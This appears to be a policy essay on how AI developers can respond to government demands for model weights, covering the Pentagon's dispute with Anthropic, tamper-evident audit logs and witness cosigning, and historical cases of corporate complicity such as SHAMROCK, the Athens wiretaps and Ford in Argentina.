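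The Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei in February that he had many suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own contract for classified work the day after the ban. OpenAI said its contract had limits similar to Anthropic's, but the contract language it published may allow the Pentagon nearly any lawful use.

Anthropic's losses are hard to measure. It told Lin that the full set of measures would cost it at least half of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026. After the September ruling, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported the company's claim that the designation had already cost it billions. No court has established that figure. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on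 the Nasdaq in November, the most any company has raised that way. A smaller developer that depended on military contracts might not have survived long enough to win in August.

### How far the case applies to keyholders

The dispute was about contract terms and the restrictions in Anthropic's models. Nobody challenged the company's internal approval rules, and neither court considered them. The government never invoked the Defense Production Act, so no judge decided whether it could compel Anthropic to do anything. The government also had no need to demand access, because Claude was already running on its systems. The case is therefore good evidence about how a government may punish a refusal and how courts review the punishment, but weak evidence about what happens when an order requires keyholders to approve something.

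According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon could call them in real time to seek an exception to one of the two limits. They were offering some flexibility, but in his March memo Michael described it as a claim to "an approval role in the operational decision chain" and listed it among the reasons the risk had grown. Any rule that lets an AI developer's staff approve or refuse individual military operations would probably draw a similar reaction.

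A rule about who may copy weights out of the company is easier to defend because it does not interfere with a system soldiers already rely on. A rule about delivering new versions falls somewhere in between. Claude models do not update themselves, so keyholders could hold up the delivery of each new version. According to the petition, the D.C. Circuit read "manipulate" broadly enough to include arranging or controlling a product. A government lawyer might argue that keyholders who can withhold the next version control the product's operation, an argument neither court had to consider.

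### A signature as a shield

Part of the objection to formal process does not depend on how courts rule. The Defense Production Act gives companies immunity for complying with an order even if the order is invalid, so a company's lawyers may prefer a legally doubtful order to an informal request. The order removes one of their best reasons to refuse, that users, shareholders or business partners might sue.

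Congress can also protect companies from lawsuits after the fact. In 2008, it blocked suits against telephone companies that had helped with warrantless surveillance after September 11, 2001. One way to qualify was for the attorney general to certify that the company had received a written request describing the programme as lawful and authorized by the president. The companies did not have to show that the programme was in fact lawful, so the paperwork was valuable to them mainly as legal protection.

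There is a reasonable case for such shields, because without one a keyholder could face prosecution for refusing an order and a lawsuit for obeying it. A shield also gives the company's lawyers a selfish reason to read the order narrowly. It covers acts that result from complying, so a company that hands over more than the order requires may lose its protection. Under an informal arrangement, nobody has defined what counts as too much.

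Staff may be easier to reassure than lawyers. Colonel Kim Moon-sang held up the helicopters in Seoul because nobody would tell him clearly what they were for. A signed order with a plausible purpose might have quickly satisfied him. An engineer who would be suspicious of a stranger's phone call may likewise approve a request to copy the weights because it has a letterhead, a statute number and her general counsel's initials.

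How much harm this does depends on how often staff would have refused the informal request. In the earlier example of 100 informal demands, 47 remained after the company required a written order, including two of the 20 that had no legal authority (all figures are illustrative). If the company obeys all 47 orders but its staff would have granted only 30 of the original demands by phone, the rule has increased the number granted.

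The rule still helps with the demands that have no legal authority, unless staff would have refused at least 18 of those 20 without it. Few companies could count on their staff to refuse that many, especially when the official calls the chief executive first. But a company with unusually stubborn staff could make things worse by telling them a signature settles the matter. The rule should make a signed order necessary for approval but not sufficient. Lawyers should still check the order, and the company should be ready to contest it.

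If the company has to comply, it can limit how much legitimacy it gives the government. It can state in writing that it is complying under protest, supply only what the order requires, and tell the keyholders that it disputes the order's validity. Otherwise, an employee who hears only that "legal has approved it" may reasonably conclude that the company sees nothing wrong.

### Why an order may still be better than a favour

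Doing the government a favour can also set a precedent. The telegraph companies in Operation SHAMROCK gave the government their customers' messages for three decades after one informal agreement. No court could overturn the arrangement, because nobody outside it knew enough to sue. By contrast, when the D.C. Circuit interpreted the 2018 act in September, Anthropic could ask for a rehearing within three weeks, and Congress could read the opinion and change the law.

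An order also identifies who is responsible. Hegseth signed the designations and Michael signed the risk memo. Lin could then point out that a Pentagon regulation assigns the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, and that Michael was the person negotiating with the company. If the government had only given contractors a verbal instruction, Anthropic might not have learned who had made the assessment, or whether anyone had.

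The limits of a government order matter most when its effects can be reversed. A court can cancel a designation or let a supplier back into a market, but it can do little once model weights have been copied. A written order for weights therefore restrains the government much less if the company complies before a judge has reviewed it.

### When courts defer

These advantages depend on judges being willing to rule against the government. American judges often defer to officials on national security, but not always. In 2021, courts blocked the Pentagon's designations of two Chinese technology companies, Luokung and Xiaomi, because the Pentagon had not properly justified them. Lin accepted that she owed the government deference and still found no evidence for its claims.

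The D.C. Circuit was more deferential. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Those two later wrote that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". Even a company that wins in that court may not get its label removed. In August 2026, the court found that the Pentagon had denied due process to Hesai, which it had labelled a Chinese military company, but left the label in place and sent the decision back for reconsideration.

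The table uses the earlier assumptions to show how many of the same 100 demands officials would make formally as courts become more deferential, and so less likely to rule against them.

| Legal authority (illustrative) | Informal demands | Formal demands, ordinary review | Adverse rulings 40% less likely | Adverse rulings 90% less likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Arguable | 50 | 15 | 50 | 50 |
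| None | 20 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 47 | 82 | 100 |

Under moderate deference, officials with no legal authority gain little, but every demand with an arguable legal basis gets through. Hegseth's use of section 4713 had such a basis, since two judges accepted it and one did not. Under extreme deference, requiring a written order stops no demands, and it does harm if it leads staff to comply when they would otherwise have refused.

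Where judges answer to the government, an official can get a court order as easily as he can write a letter. The company has little to gain from litigation, and the order may persuade employees and foreign customers that the demand was independently reviewed. A developer with offices or data centres in such a country should decide in advance what it will keep there. It may be able to offer access to a model that runs elsewhere, without storing the weights or employing keyholders within reach of those courts. If it has to obey an order, it should not cite the court's approval as evidence that the demand was proper.

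## Can an audit log survive a government that wants it gone?

A company that loses in court, or never gets there, can still keep a record of what officials demanded and who agreed to it. But companies usually store audit logs on their own computers, so an order that binds the keyholders can cover the log too. Officials could make the company hand over the log and learn who approved the demand and who objected. They could let the company keep the log but forbid it to show anyone. They could also order the company to delete entries or stop logging. Sometimes no order is needed, as when the telegraph companies in Operation SHAMROCK decided for themselves to keep no documents.

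No log design can stop a company from destroying its own files, but engineers can make sure outsiders notice and put copies where one order won't reach all of them.

### From a hash to a witnessed log

A hash, the short string that can serve as a fingerprint for model weights, can also identify a log entry. In a hash chain, the simplest tamper-evident log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose entry 3 records that an engineer copied the weights for a government agency. If someone later edits entry 3, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 4. They can replace the hash stored in entry 4, but that changes entry 4's own hash, so they also have to update entry 5, and so on to the end of the log.

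A short program on the company's own computers could make all those changes quickly. A hash chain is therefore little use against the company, or against a government directing it, unless somebody outside has a copy of the latest hash. The company signs that hash digitally, together with the time and the number of entries, and sends it to an outside witness. Because the hash depends on every earlier entry, rewriting the log later would produce a different hash from the one the witness holds. The company can't plausibly claim that the witness made up the old hash, because it has the company's signature on it.

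Hash chains are slow to check, because an auditor who wants to confirm that entry 3 belongs to the log has to work through everything that came after it. A Merkle tree solves this by combining the hashes in pairs. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, which documents the logging software Trillian, explains the method with four records. With eight entries, it goes like this:

- The company hashes each entry, which gives H1 to H8.
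- It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, which gives H12, H34, H56 and H78.
- It does the same again to get H1234 and H5678.
- It hashes those two together to get a single hash, the root. The company signs the root and sends it to the witnesses.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company gives the auditor the entry and three hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. She hashes the entry herself to get H3. She combines H3 with H4 to get H34, then H12 with H34 to get H1234, then H1234 with H5678 to get the root. If her result matches the root that the witnesses hold, entry 3 was in the log when the company signed it, and nobody has altered the entry since. She doesn't need to see the other seven entries.

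The proof needs one more hash each time the log doubles in size. A proof for a log with a million entries therefore needs about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, that is only 640 bytes.

The auditor also needs to know that the company has only added to the log. Suppose the log grows from eight entries to twelve. The new root is the hash of the old root combined with one hash that covers entries 9 to 12. The company supplies that hash, and the auditor combines it with the old root she already has. If the result matches the new root, the first eight entries are unchanged. Logs of other sizes may require a few more hashes.

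Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* requires an untrusted log keeper to prove both that an entry is still present and that today's log agrees with yesterday's. Their tree-based design handled more than 1,750 new events a second, far more than any approval log needs. But it protects only what was recorded before the keeper became dishonest, and nobody knows in advance when that will be. A company should therefore send out summaries often. If it sends one every ten minutes and the government orders it at noon to erase entries, it can't erase anything logged before 11:50 without somebody noticing.

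The witnesses can only detect deletions. If the company deletes the text of entry 3 but keeps H3, the rest of the log can still be verified, and anyone can see that a third entry existed and is now missing. If the company destroys everything, a witness can still prove that the log had eight entries at a certain time. But nobody can recover an entry from its hash. To save the contents, the company has to give an encrypted copy of the log to someone beyond the government's reach, and preferably give the decryption key to someone else. Anyone who keeps secrets for other people becomes a tempting target, a point that *Acsesor*, a later proposal for making the storage and recovery of such secrets auditable, makes about password and key services.

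### Why more witnesses do help

Adding witnesses can help a lot to protect an audit log against a government order, whereas adding keyholders does little. Officials must silence every witness to hide a change in the log, because one surviving copy of the signed root is enough to expose it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company has ten witnesses in its own country, and one order has a 0.95 probability of silencing them all. If the company replaces three of them with witnesses abroad, each with an independent 0.2 probability of giving in to pressure, the chance of silencing all ten falls to 0.95 × 0.2³, or less than 1 percent. The witnesses abroad don't have to be brave or well informed, because they only have to keep a string of characters that reveals nothing about the company's business.

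A company under orders might instead try to keep two logs, showing one to the courts and the other to everyone else. Witnesses can prevent this if enough of them must sign each summary. With seven witnesses and a rule that five must sign, two rival versions would need ten signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. If no more than two witnesses are dishonest, at least one of those three would be honest and would refuse to sign the second version.

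### Apple, the FBI and witness cosigning

Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, designed a system called CoSi that lets thousands of witnesses sign the same statement. One of their concerns was that a government could force a software maker to sign a compromised update and send it to particular users.

Collecting thousands of separate signatures would be slow, so CoSi adds them together. Each witness has a secret number x and publishes a key, Gˣ, from which nobody can feasibly recover x. For each statement S, the process has four steps:

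- The company announces that it wants a statement signed.
- Each witness picks a fresh random number v and sends back Gᵛ. The company multiplies these together to get V.
- The company hashes V together with S to get a number c, and sends c to everyone.
- Each witness replies with v − cx, and the company adds up the replies to get r.

The signature is the pair c and r. To check it, anyone can multiply the witnesses' public keys together to get X, then compute Gʳ × Xᶜ. The terms containing the secret keys cancel and leave V, and hashing V with S should give c again. The company can't fake a witness's reply because it doesn't know that witness's secret key, x. If some witnesses are offline, the signature includes a list of who was missing.

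Syta and colleagues simulated slow international connections and got 8,192 witnesses to sign in slightly over two seconds. The signature is about 100 bytes when nearly all of them sign. They also added CoSi to Google's software for Certificate Transparency, which publicly logs the certificates that identify websites. This took about 315 lines of code and less than a week of one person's work, so the effort required is a poor reason for an AI developer not to have witnesses.

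CoSi guarantees that the witnesses have seen a statement and have not immediately found anything wrong with it. They can check that log entries are in sequence and that nobody has revised the earlier ones, but they can't check whether an entry is true or an order is lawful. The guarantee depends on who the witnesses are. Requiring ten signatures protects against an attacker only if the attacker controls nine witnesses or fewer, so the company can't let just anyone join, or the attacker could sign up under a hundred names. One remedy is to group witnesses by region and require signatures from several regions.

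Bryan Ford, one of CoSi's designers, promoted it during Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI. He wrote in Princeton CITP's *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency* that even if Apple won in public, people would still worry that a government could secretly force it to sign compromised software. Under his proposal, a phone would install only updates that enough witnesses had signed, so it would reject any update that had been kept secret from them. SC Magazine reports that he suggested civil liberties groups, other software companies, corporate customers and even foreign governments as witnesses.

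This works for phones because the phone itself rejects the update, and Apple can't easily change what a phone checks after selling it. A government computer with a copy of model weights will run them whether or not any witness has signed anything. An AI developer would have to put the check earlier, for example in a storage system that decrypts the weights only after witnesses have signed a log entry for the request. But the developer controls that system, so a government could order it to remove the check. Removing it would take time and involve more engineers, and the software change might leave its own trace. The check would therefore be an obstacle, but a much weaker one than a hundred million phones that reject an update.

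### Proving that a secret entry exists

A developer can't publish its log, because it contains security details, personal names and perhaps classified demands. Publishing plain hashes of the entries is risky too, because entries are short and predictable. Someone who suspects a certain engineer approved a copy on June 12 could write out that entry with each of the day's 1,440 minutes, hash every version, and see whether one matches a published hash.

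The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it. The result is a cryptographic commitment, meaning that outsiders can't tell what is in it and the company can't change what it committed to. When secrecy is no longer necessary, the company "opens" the commitment by revealing the entry and the random number, and anyone can recompute the hash. The company should keep copies of both the entry and the random number outside its own systems, since it can't prove what the entry was without the number.

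If a developer published a commitment only when it received a government demand, publishing it would reveal that something had happened, even if the commitment was never opened, and could break a secrecy clause. The developer can more safely publish one root every ten minutes that covers all the company's log entries, most of them routine. The demand is then one entry among thousands, and nobody can tell from the published root that it is there.

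Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, applied commitments to surveillance orders in the United States. Courts often seal these orders and forbid companies to tell the people affected. Judges then forget to unseal them, so seals that were meant to be temporary become permanent. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had proposed that courts publish a cover sheet with basic facts about each sealed order. The proposed system goes further by linking each step to the one before:

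- The judge who issues an order posts a commitment to it on a public ledger, with the date on which the seal expires.
- The agency posts a commitment to the request it sends the company, with a zero-knowledge argument that the request matches an order. A zero-knowledge argument convinces people that a statement is true without telling them anything else.
- The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over, and a similar argument that it supplied only what the order covered.

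A prosecutor in Brooklyn forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on someone he was romantically interested in. Under this system, he would have had no matching commitment from a judge, so he could not have produced a valid argument. Anyone watching the ledger could have noticed.

The courts could also publish totals without revealing individual cases. Each judge would split her figures into twelve pieces that are meaningless on their own and send one to each of twelve appeals courts. The appeals courts would then compute the total together. In tests, their part took under 20 seconds for 1,000 judges.

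Frankle and colleagues assume that agencies and companies may cheat but that courts follow the rules. They acknowledge that no technology can force people to log what they really do. If only the agency or only the company cheats, the other can report it. If the two collude, they can post nothing to the log. The remaining safeguard is the trial, where a judge can ask whether the agency documented how it got its evidence.

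The first and last of these checks would often be missing when a government wants a model. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 came from a cabinet secretary, so there was no judge to post the first commitment. A government that has obtained model weights also has no reason to bring them to a trial. A legislature could require departments to post commitments to their own orders, but a developer can't. On its own, a developer can post a commitment to each demand it receives and each response it gives. If a demand later becomes public, the developer can then prove when the demand arrived and what it contained.

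### What never reaches the log

The log's cryptography can't reveal an action that nobody enters. Officials could order the company to copy the weights from a backup that the logging system doesn't cover, or to record the copy as routine maintenance. The false entry would get a hash, a place in the tree and witness signatures like any other entry.

Once weights run on government systems, the developer usually can't see how anyone uses them, as Judge Lin found in Anthropic's case. The only log is then the agency's own. Forethought proposes that US law designate logs of government AI use as federal records, which agencies can't discard at will. It also suggests that civil society groups request them under freedom-of-information law, though much of the most sensitive use is classified.

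Even when the model stays on the developer's servers, the contract may prevent logging. Under zero data retention, the developer does not keep the customer's prompts or the model's answers after delivering the answers. Forethought says government contracts often require this, which is one reason it thinks companies are badly placed to police what governments do with AI. It mentions this in passing, without a source, so it is hard to know how common the requirement is. Agencies have a good reason to want it, because stored prompts would be valuable to a foreign spy.

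A developer might still know from its billing records that an agency used a model heavily on a certain night, but not what for. Cryptographic commitments could fill part of this gap. The developer would compute a commitment to each exchange, send the agency the random number used to make it, and delete everything except the commitment. The agency would keep the text. An inspector general could later check the agency's records against the developer's commitments to find out whether the agency had altered or dropped anything. The developer would have kept nothing that a spy could read, although a cautious agency might still say that keeping the commitments breaks the contract.

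### The Athens wiretaps

In 2004 and 2005, someone tapped the mobile phones of about 100 people in Greece, including Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis, several of his ministers, the mayor of Athens, journalists and activists. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs the case from parliamentary testimony and technical documents. The tapping relied on covert software rather than a legal order to the company, but the case is one of the best-documented examples of missing logs hampering an investigation.

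The victims were customers of Vodafone Greece. The computers that routed its calls, made by the Swedish company Ericsson, had built-in software for wiretapping. Ericsson sold a separate program for managing lawful taps, which recorded each request. An auditor could compare the taps with the recorded requests, and a tap without a request would almost certainly be illegal. Vodafone had received the tapping software in a 2003 upgrade but had not bought the management program, so it had no record of requests to check the taps against.

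The intruders added about 6,500 lines of their own code, which started taps directly, hid the list of tapped numbers in its own memory, and sent a copy of each call to one of 14 prepaid "shadow" phones. If an operator typed an ordinary command followed by six spaces, the system switched off its transaction log and the alarm meant to go off when the log was disabled.

On January 24, 2005, the intruders updated their code and accidentally blocked other people's text messages. Ericsson investigated the complaints and found the tapped numbers in snapshots of the system's memory, which the system took routinely, mainly for repairing faults. On March 8, before the police were involved, Vodafone's chief executive ordered the rogue software removed. The shadow phones went dead, so nobody could trace them while they were in use. EDRi's *Government communication illegally wiretapped in Greece* likewise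 reports that the company acted too soon for anyone to trace the perpetrators.

Investigators then found that much of the other evidence was gone:

| Missing record | Why it was missing | What it might have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for taps | Vodafone had not bought the program that records them | That nobody had authorized the taps |
| Transaction logs | Vodafone kept them for five days, to leave room for billing data | How and when someone installed the software |
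| Access logs on two of three servers | An upgrade wiped them in July 2005, and there were no backups | Who had logged in to manage the exchanges |
| Visitor books at one exchange | Vodafone destroyed them after the usual six months | Who was in the building when the update went wrong |

Vodafone destroyed its visitor books and wiped the servers while the investigation was under way. The books may have been the worst loss because, according to a state report, the last person to use the exchange before the text messages failed had a visitor's badge. In 2007, Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote that the culprits were still unknown, in large part because of how Vodafone had handled its logs.

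Investigators later made more progress, using records that nobody at Vodafone had kept for that purpose. The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015) reports that they traced four of the shadow phones to a shop in Piraeus, and that someone had put the SIM card from one of them into a phone registered to the US embassy. In February 2015, ten years after the discovery, Greece issued an arrest warrant for a CIA official. By then, there had been five investigations and more than 500 witnesses.

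The Intercept also cites an unnamed former US intelligence official, who said that the Greek government secretly approved the tapping to protect the 2004 Olympics and that the NSA turned it back on afterwards without permission. If that is true, a written request with an end date could have shown which taps the government had agreed to.

The case also suggests which records to protect. The snapshots and phone records survived partly because they had ordinary uses, and the intruders either could not reach them or did not think of them. *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007), a commentary on the affair, therefore addresses its lesson about logging to everyone who designs or runs a system, not only to security staff. At an AI developer, the equivalents would be network traffic figures, cloud bills and door-badge records. Model weights are so large that copying them should show up in the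 traffic figures even if the approval log has no entry for it. It would help if different people or companies kept each set of records.

### When is a gap evidence?

Vodafone's missing records do not show that the company was hiding something. It routinely deleted transaction logs every five days, and a careless upgrade can destroy data. The lack of backups is more suspicious because it broke company policy, but companies often break their own policies.

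A gap is good evidence of concealment only if it would rarely happen by accident. Suppose that an investigator starts with a 1 percent suspicion that a government made a company hide a transfer of weights, and then discovers that the log for that day is missing. If the company did hide a transfer, there is a 90 percent chance that the log would be missing. What she should conclude depends on how often the company loses logs anyway (all figures are illustrative):

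- If it loses them on 30 percent of days, a missing log is three times as likely under concealment as under carelessness. Her suspicion should rise from 1 percent to about 3 percent.
- If it loses them on one day in a thousand, a missing log is 900 times as likely under concealment. Her suspicion should rise to about 90 percent.

Sloppy record-keeping therefore protects people who want to hide something, even if nobody planned it that way. At a company like Anthropic, which reportedly did not notice for eleven months that a safety filter was missing, an investigator would have to take innocent explanations seriously. Witnesses who expect a summary every ten minutes make those explanations less plausible, because they can ask why as soon as one fails to arrive. The company can usually repair a real fault within hours and show that the log is intact. If it can't, or isn't allowed to answer,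 the witnesses can report a dated gap, even though they don't know the cause.

Comparing records that should match is even more informative. Vodafone couldn't compare taps with requests for taps. If it had been able to, a tap without a request would have pointed to a crime, no matter why the request was missing. A developer could automatically compare every decryption of its weights with the approvals on file, and send the number of mismatches to its witnesses with each summary.

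### Protecting the people in the log

A complete log contains the names of employees who refused. An official who obtains it learns whom to pressure before the next demand, or whom to have replaced. Making the log tamper-evident worsens this risk, because the company can no longer remove a name without detection.

Innocent people can suffer too, because a log usually records what someone did but not why. According to The Intercept, Greece's communications privacy authority named Costas Tsalikidis, Vodafone's head of network planning, as the employee who accepted delivery of the upgrade containing the tapping software. He died, apparently by suicide, the day after Vodafone removed the rogue code. People have speculated ever since about whether he had helped the intruders or discovered them, and his signature for a routine delivery can't show either. Prevelakis and Spinellis found that nobody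 had established that he was involved.

The simplest protection is to leave names out of the main log. Each keyholder gets a number, and an outside law firm keeps the list that links numbers to names. Looking up a name requires two people and creates its own log entry. A government that demanded the log would not get the names by default. It could still order the company to get the list, but the lawyers could ask a court to limit the request.

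Cryptography can hide the names more thoroughly. Syta and colleagues note that threshold signatures, which a set number of people produce together, often make it impossible to tell who took part. Group and ring signatures show that some member of a group signed, but not which one. Frankle and colleagues suggest them for judges who worry that criminals could learn something from seeing which court approved surveillance.

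This works much better for 900 federal judges than for five keyholders. If a request needs three approvals out of five and fails, at least three keyholders did not approve it, so an official who accuses one at random is right at least 60 percent of the time. He could also ask all five. Hiding the approvers also makes it harder to hold a keyholder accountable for helping with something illegal, as they should be. Group signatures are the better choice here because, unlike ring signatures, they let a designated person identify the signer when a court requires it.

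The log should treat refusals differently from approvals, because the company has to be able to prove that three people approved an action but rarely needs to prove who declined. A keyholder who refused may need that proof herself years later, if someone accuses her of having gone along. She could put a commitment to her decision in the log and keep the random number needed to open it. The company then couldn't reveal her choice even if ordered to, though a court might order her to reveal it. Every keyholder should post a commitment, whatever she decides, so that posting one doesn't mark her as a refuser. She should keep the number off her work laptop, which the company can wipe when it dismisses her.

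## Does preserved evidence lead to accountability?

A log that survives intact leads to accountability only if somebody with authority finds it, a court or legislature is able to act on it, and a punishment or a change in the law follows.

### Four links in a chain

Suppose a government unlawfully makes an AI developer hand over model weights. The figures that follow are illustrative. There is a 0.5 chance that the record of the demand survives. If it survives, there is a 0.5 chance that someone with authority finds it. If they do, there is a 0.3 chance that a court or legislature can act, and if it can, a 0.4 chance that a sanction or reform follows. The chance that all four happen is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.03, or 3 percent.

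| Change (illustrative) | Chance of a sanction or reform |
|---|---|
| No change | 3% |
| The record survives with probability 0.9 | 5.4% |
| The record always survives | 6% |
| A court or legislature can act with probability 0.6 | 6% |
| Survival 0.9 and ability to act 0.6 | 10.8% |

Even a perfect log can only double the original 3 percent, because the other three links multiply to 0.06.

This may understate the value of a good log, which can also strengthen the later links. Investigators can question outside witnesses who know the log exists. If its entries name the official who made the demand, a court also has less to reconstruct. Suppose a better log raises the chance of survival to 0.9, of discovery to 0.7, and of a sanction to 0.5. The overall chance is then about 9 percent, three times the original. The developer still can't do much about the third link, since it doesn't decide what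 courts may hear.

### The Church Committee

The Senate's Church Committee had the power to demand documents but spent months finding out what to ask for. L. Britt Snider, one of two staff members assigned to investigate the NSA in early 1975, describes the search in *Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA* (1999). He and his colleague started with a one-paragraph description from a government manual and an inaccurate magazine article. They interviewed retired NSA employees, whose most serious complaints were about parking spaces and faked timesheets.

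The first real lead came from the CIA, which had told its employees to report any past abuses they knew of. In May 1975 the committee received the resulting 800 pages. They mentioned the NSA twice, once in connection with an office in New York where the NSA copied telegrams. The NSA did not explain the office until late August, after a leak to *The New York Times*. A retired deputy director, Louis Tordella, then told Snider most of the story of Operation SHAMROCK at his home one Sunday in September.

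None of the three telegraph companies could find any record of its agreement with the government, and only one could produce a witness who had helped set it up. In November, the Church Committee said it had reviewed "all existing documentation". Four months later, an NSA employee found a file of Army memos about the original meetings in 1945, and nine more documents soon turned up at the National Archives. They showed that the companies had sought assurances against prosecution in 1947 and again in 1949. Between those requests, the defence secretary had quietly tried to get Congress to make the arrangement clearly legal.

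Snider found it highly suspicious that the documents appeared only after his investigation had ended. He also doubted the companies' claim that they had no records, but the committee was about to close, so he had no time to pursue it. The records had survived for three decades, but they reached him too late to guide his questions. If the companies had kept a log that outsiders knew about, he could have asked for it in January 1975.

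The resolution that created the committee also gave it an unusual power: a majority of members could vote to release classified information. President Ford telephoned members to try to stop them from publishing the SHAMROCK report, and his attorney general appealed to them in person. According to a memo in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library (1975), the main reason for secrecy was to protect the cooperating companies. The committee voted, largely along party lines, to publish the report and name the companies. Snider knew of no other time that a congressional committee had overridden a president in this way.

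Reform followed fairly quickly. According to the NSA's history, Ford issued an executive order while the hearings were still under way. The order barred the agency from intercepting communications to or from the United States except through lawful surveillance under procedures approved by the attorney general. According to PBS, Congress then passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 in response to the committee's findings. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* (1978), a record of hearings on the bill, reprints some of those findings as appendices. The law came three years after the CIA's pages gave Snider his lead and 33 years after the first telegrams.

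The reform was less durable than it seemed at the time. Snider wrote in 1999 that agencies and companies now put their agreements in writing and had responsible officials sign them. Two years later, AT&T began helping the NSA with a programme that had no clear legal basis.

### Ford in Argentina

Argentina's military seized power on March 24, 1976. Over the following months, it abducted 24 workers from a Ford factory in Buenos Aires province, most of them at work on the assembly line. Forty-two years later, in December 2018, a court convicted two former Ford executives.

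The historian Victoria Basualdo, whom one of the accusing parties called as an expert witness, explains the delay in *The Ford case, 40 years later* (2019). After democracy returned, new laws restricted trials, and President Carlos Menem issued pardons in 1989 and 1990. The courts began to reopen the cases in 2001. The Ford case started in 2002, but the trial did not begin until December 2017. By then, two of the four executives allegedly involved had died, including the company's former president. Argentine law did not allow the prosecution of Ford itself.

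The court sentenced Pedro Müller, the production manager, to ten years and Héctor Sibilla, the head of security, to twelve. An appeals court upheld the sentences in September 2021, Canal Abierto (2021) reported. Sibilla has since died while an appeal to the Supreme Court was pending, according to El Cuco Digital.

The case depended on an exception to the usual time limits. Crimes against humanity have no time limit for prosecution under Argentine case law, so the defence argued that private citizens like Müller and Sibilla could not commit them. The trial court, the Tribunal Oral en lo Criminal Federal N° 1 de San Martín (2019), rejected this argument. An unlawful demand for model weights would probably be an ordinary offence, and American prosecutors have only five years to bring charges for most federal crimes. A log that investigators first read ten years later might therefore come too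 late for a prosecution, though historians could still use it.

Ford's records helped the military find its victims. CELS (2018), an Argentine human rights organization, says the company produced a list of workers for the armed forces to detain and supplied personnel files and photographs. The court learned much of this from witnesses. Argentina's Chamber of Deputies (2021) cites testimony that the names and photographs came from the workers' files. Survivors and their families also testified, and the judges visited the factory.

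Basualdo also describes telegrams that Ford sent to the captive workers' homes. The first ones told the men to report for work, and later ones dismissed them for failing to appear. Ford presumably wanted a legal basis for the dismissals, but it created dated documents that were hard to reconcile with the men's captivity.

Once Argentine courts could act, they usually convicted. By September 2018, trials over the dictatorship's crimes had produced 862 convictions and 122 acquittals, a conviction rate of about 88 percent. The fourth link was strong, and the long delay came mostly from the third link.

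### Volkswagen in Brazil

Documents played a larger part in the case against Volkswagen. During Brazil's dictatorship, the security department of the company's Brazilian subsidiary compiled files on workers, including photographs and records of their political activities, and gave the files to São Paulo's political police. Between July 28 and August 8, 1972, police arrested six of the subsidiary's employees. One of them, Lúcio Bellentani, later testified that his torture began in the factory's security room.

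The police kept the files, which eventually went to São Paulo's public archive. *Volkswagen and the Dictatorship*, an academic study of the collaboration, found 222 bulletins there that the company had written about strikes between 1978 and 1980. The study attributes the progress of the case especially to this extensive documentation, along with the statements of former workers.

Agência Brasil's *Brazil investigates Volkswagen collaboration with dictatorship* (2017) reports that Volkswagen relied on an internal inquiry in its defense and argued that no documents proved it had collaborated with the dictatorship. Anyone who had only the company's account might have believed it. A government archive could similarly hold a counterpart to an AI developer's demand log, and a later government might open that archive even if the developer has lost the log.

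Former workers filed their complaint in September 2015, according to the human rights group ECCHR. Five years later, and 48 years after the 1972 arrests, Volkswagen admitted that it had collaborated and agreed to pay R$36 million (about €5.6 million) for compensation, research and memorial projects. The settlement avoided a difficult question about time limits, since Brazilian courts had no precedent for such old claims against a private company. Several people who had built the case opposed the deal because negotiators shut out workers and social movements at the end.

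Brazil's truth commission implicated more than 120 companies in the repression, but Volkswagen was the first to be taken to court there, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Volkswagen pay-out to Brazil regime victims reopens debate on justice*. One success among 120 is less than 1 percent. The commission had already found some evidence against every company, so this rate roughly measures the last two links. The example above gave those links a combined probability of 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 percent, which looks high by comparison. However, the evidence varied between companies, and some cases may have needed more time.

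### The 2008 immunity law

A legislature can also close the courts to a case that has already started. In early 2006, Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, gave the Electronic Frontier Foundation documents about a room in San Francisco where, he said, AT&T copied internet traffic for the NSA. The foundation used them in *Hepting v. AT&T*, a suit on behalf of the company's customers. In July 2006, Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the case on state secrets grounds, allowing it to proceed.

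Two years later, Congress gave the telephone companies immunity in the FISA Amendments Act of 2008. Courts had to dismiss suits against the companies once the attorney general certified that they qualified. He could submit the details in secret, and the judge could reject the certification only if substantial evidence did not support it. Walker dismissed the suits in June 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011. For claims against the companies, the chain's third link fell to almost zero, however good Klein's documents were.

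The act did not protect the government, but *Jewel v. NSA*, a separate suit that customers brought in 2008, also failed after more than a decade, largely because of state secrecy. The act did order inspectors general to review the surveillance, so some officials outside the programme had to examine its records.

Supporters of immunity argued that companies should not be held liable for trusting the government's assurances, and that lawsuits would discourage them from helping in future emergencies. Tordella had made the second argument to Snider in 1975, and Snider at first agreed. After the committee named the telegraph companies, customers sued them and a House subcommittee berated their executives. Yet Snider later concluded that companies had kept working with the intelligence agencies but involved more lawyers. This is one insider's view, but it weakens the claim that exposure makes cooperation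 impossible.

### Murthy v. Missouri

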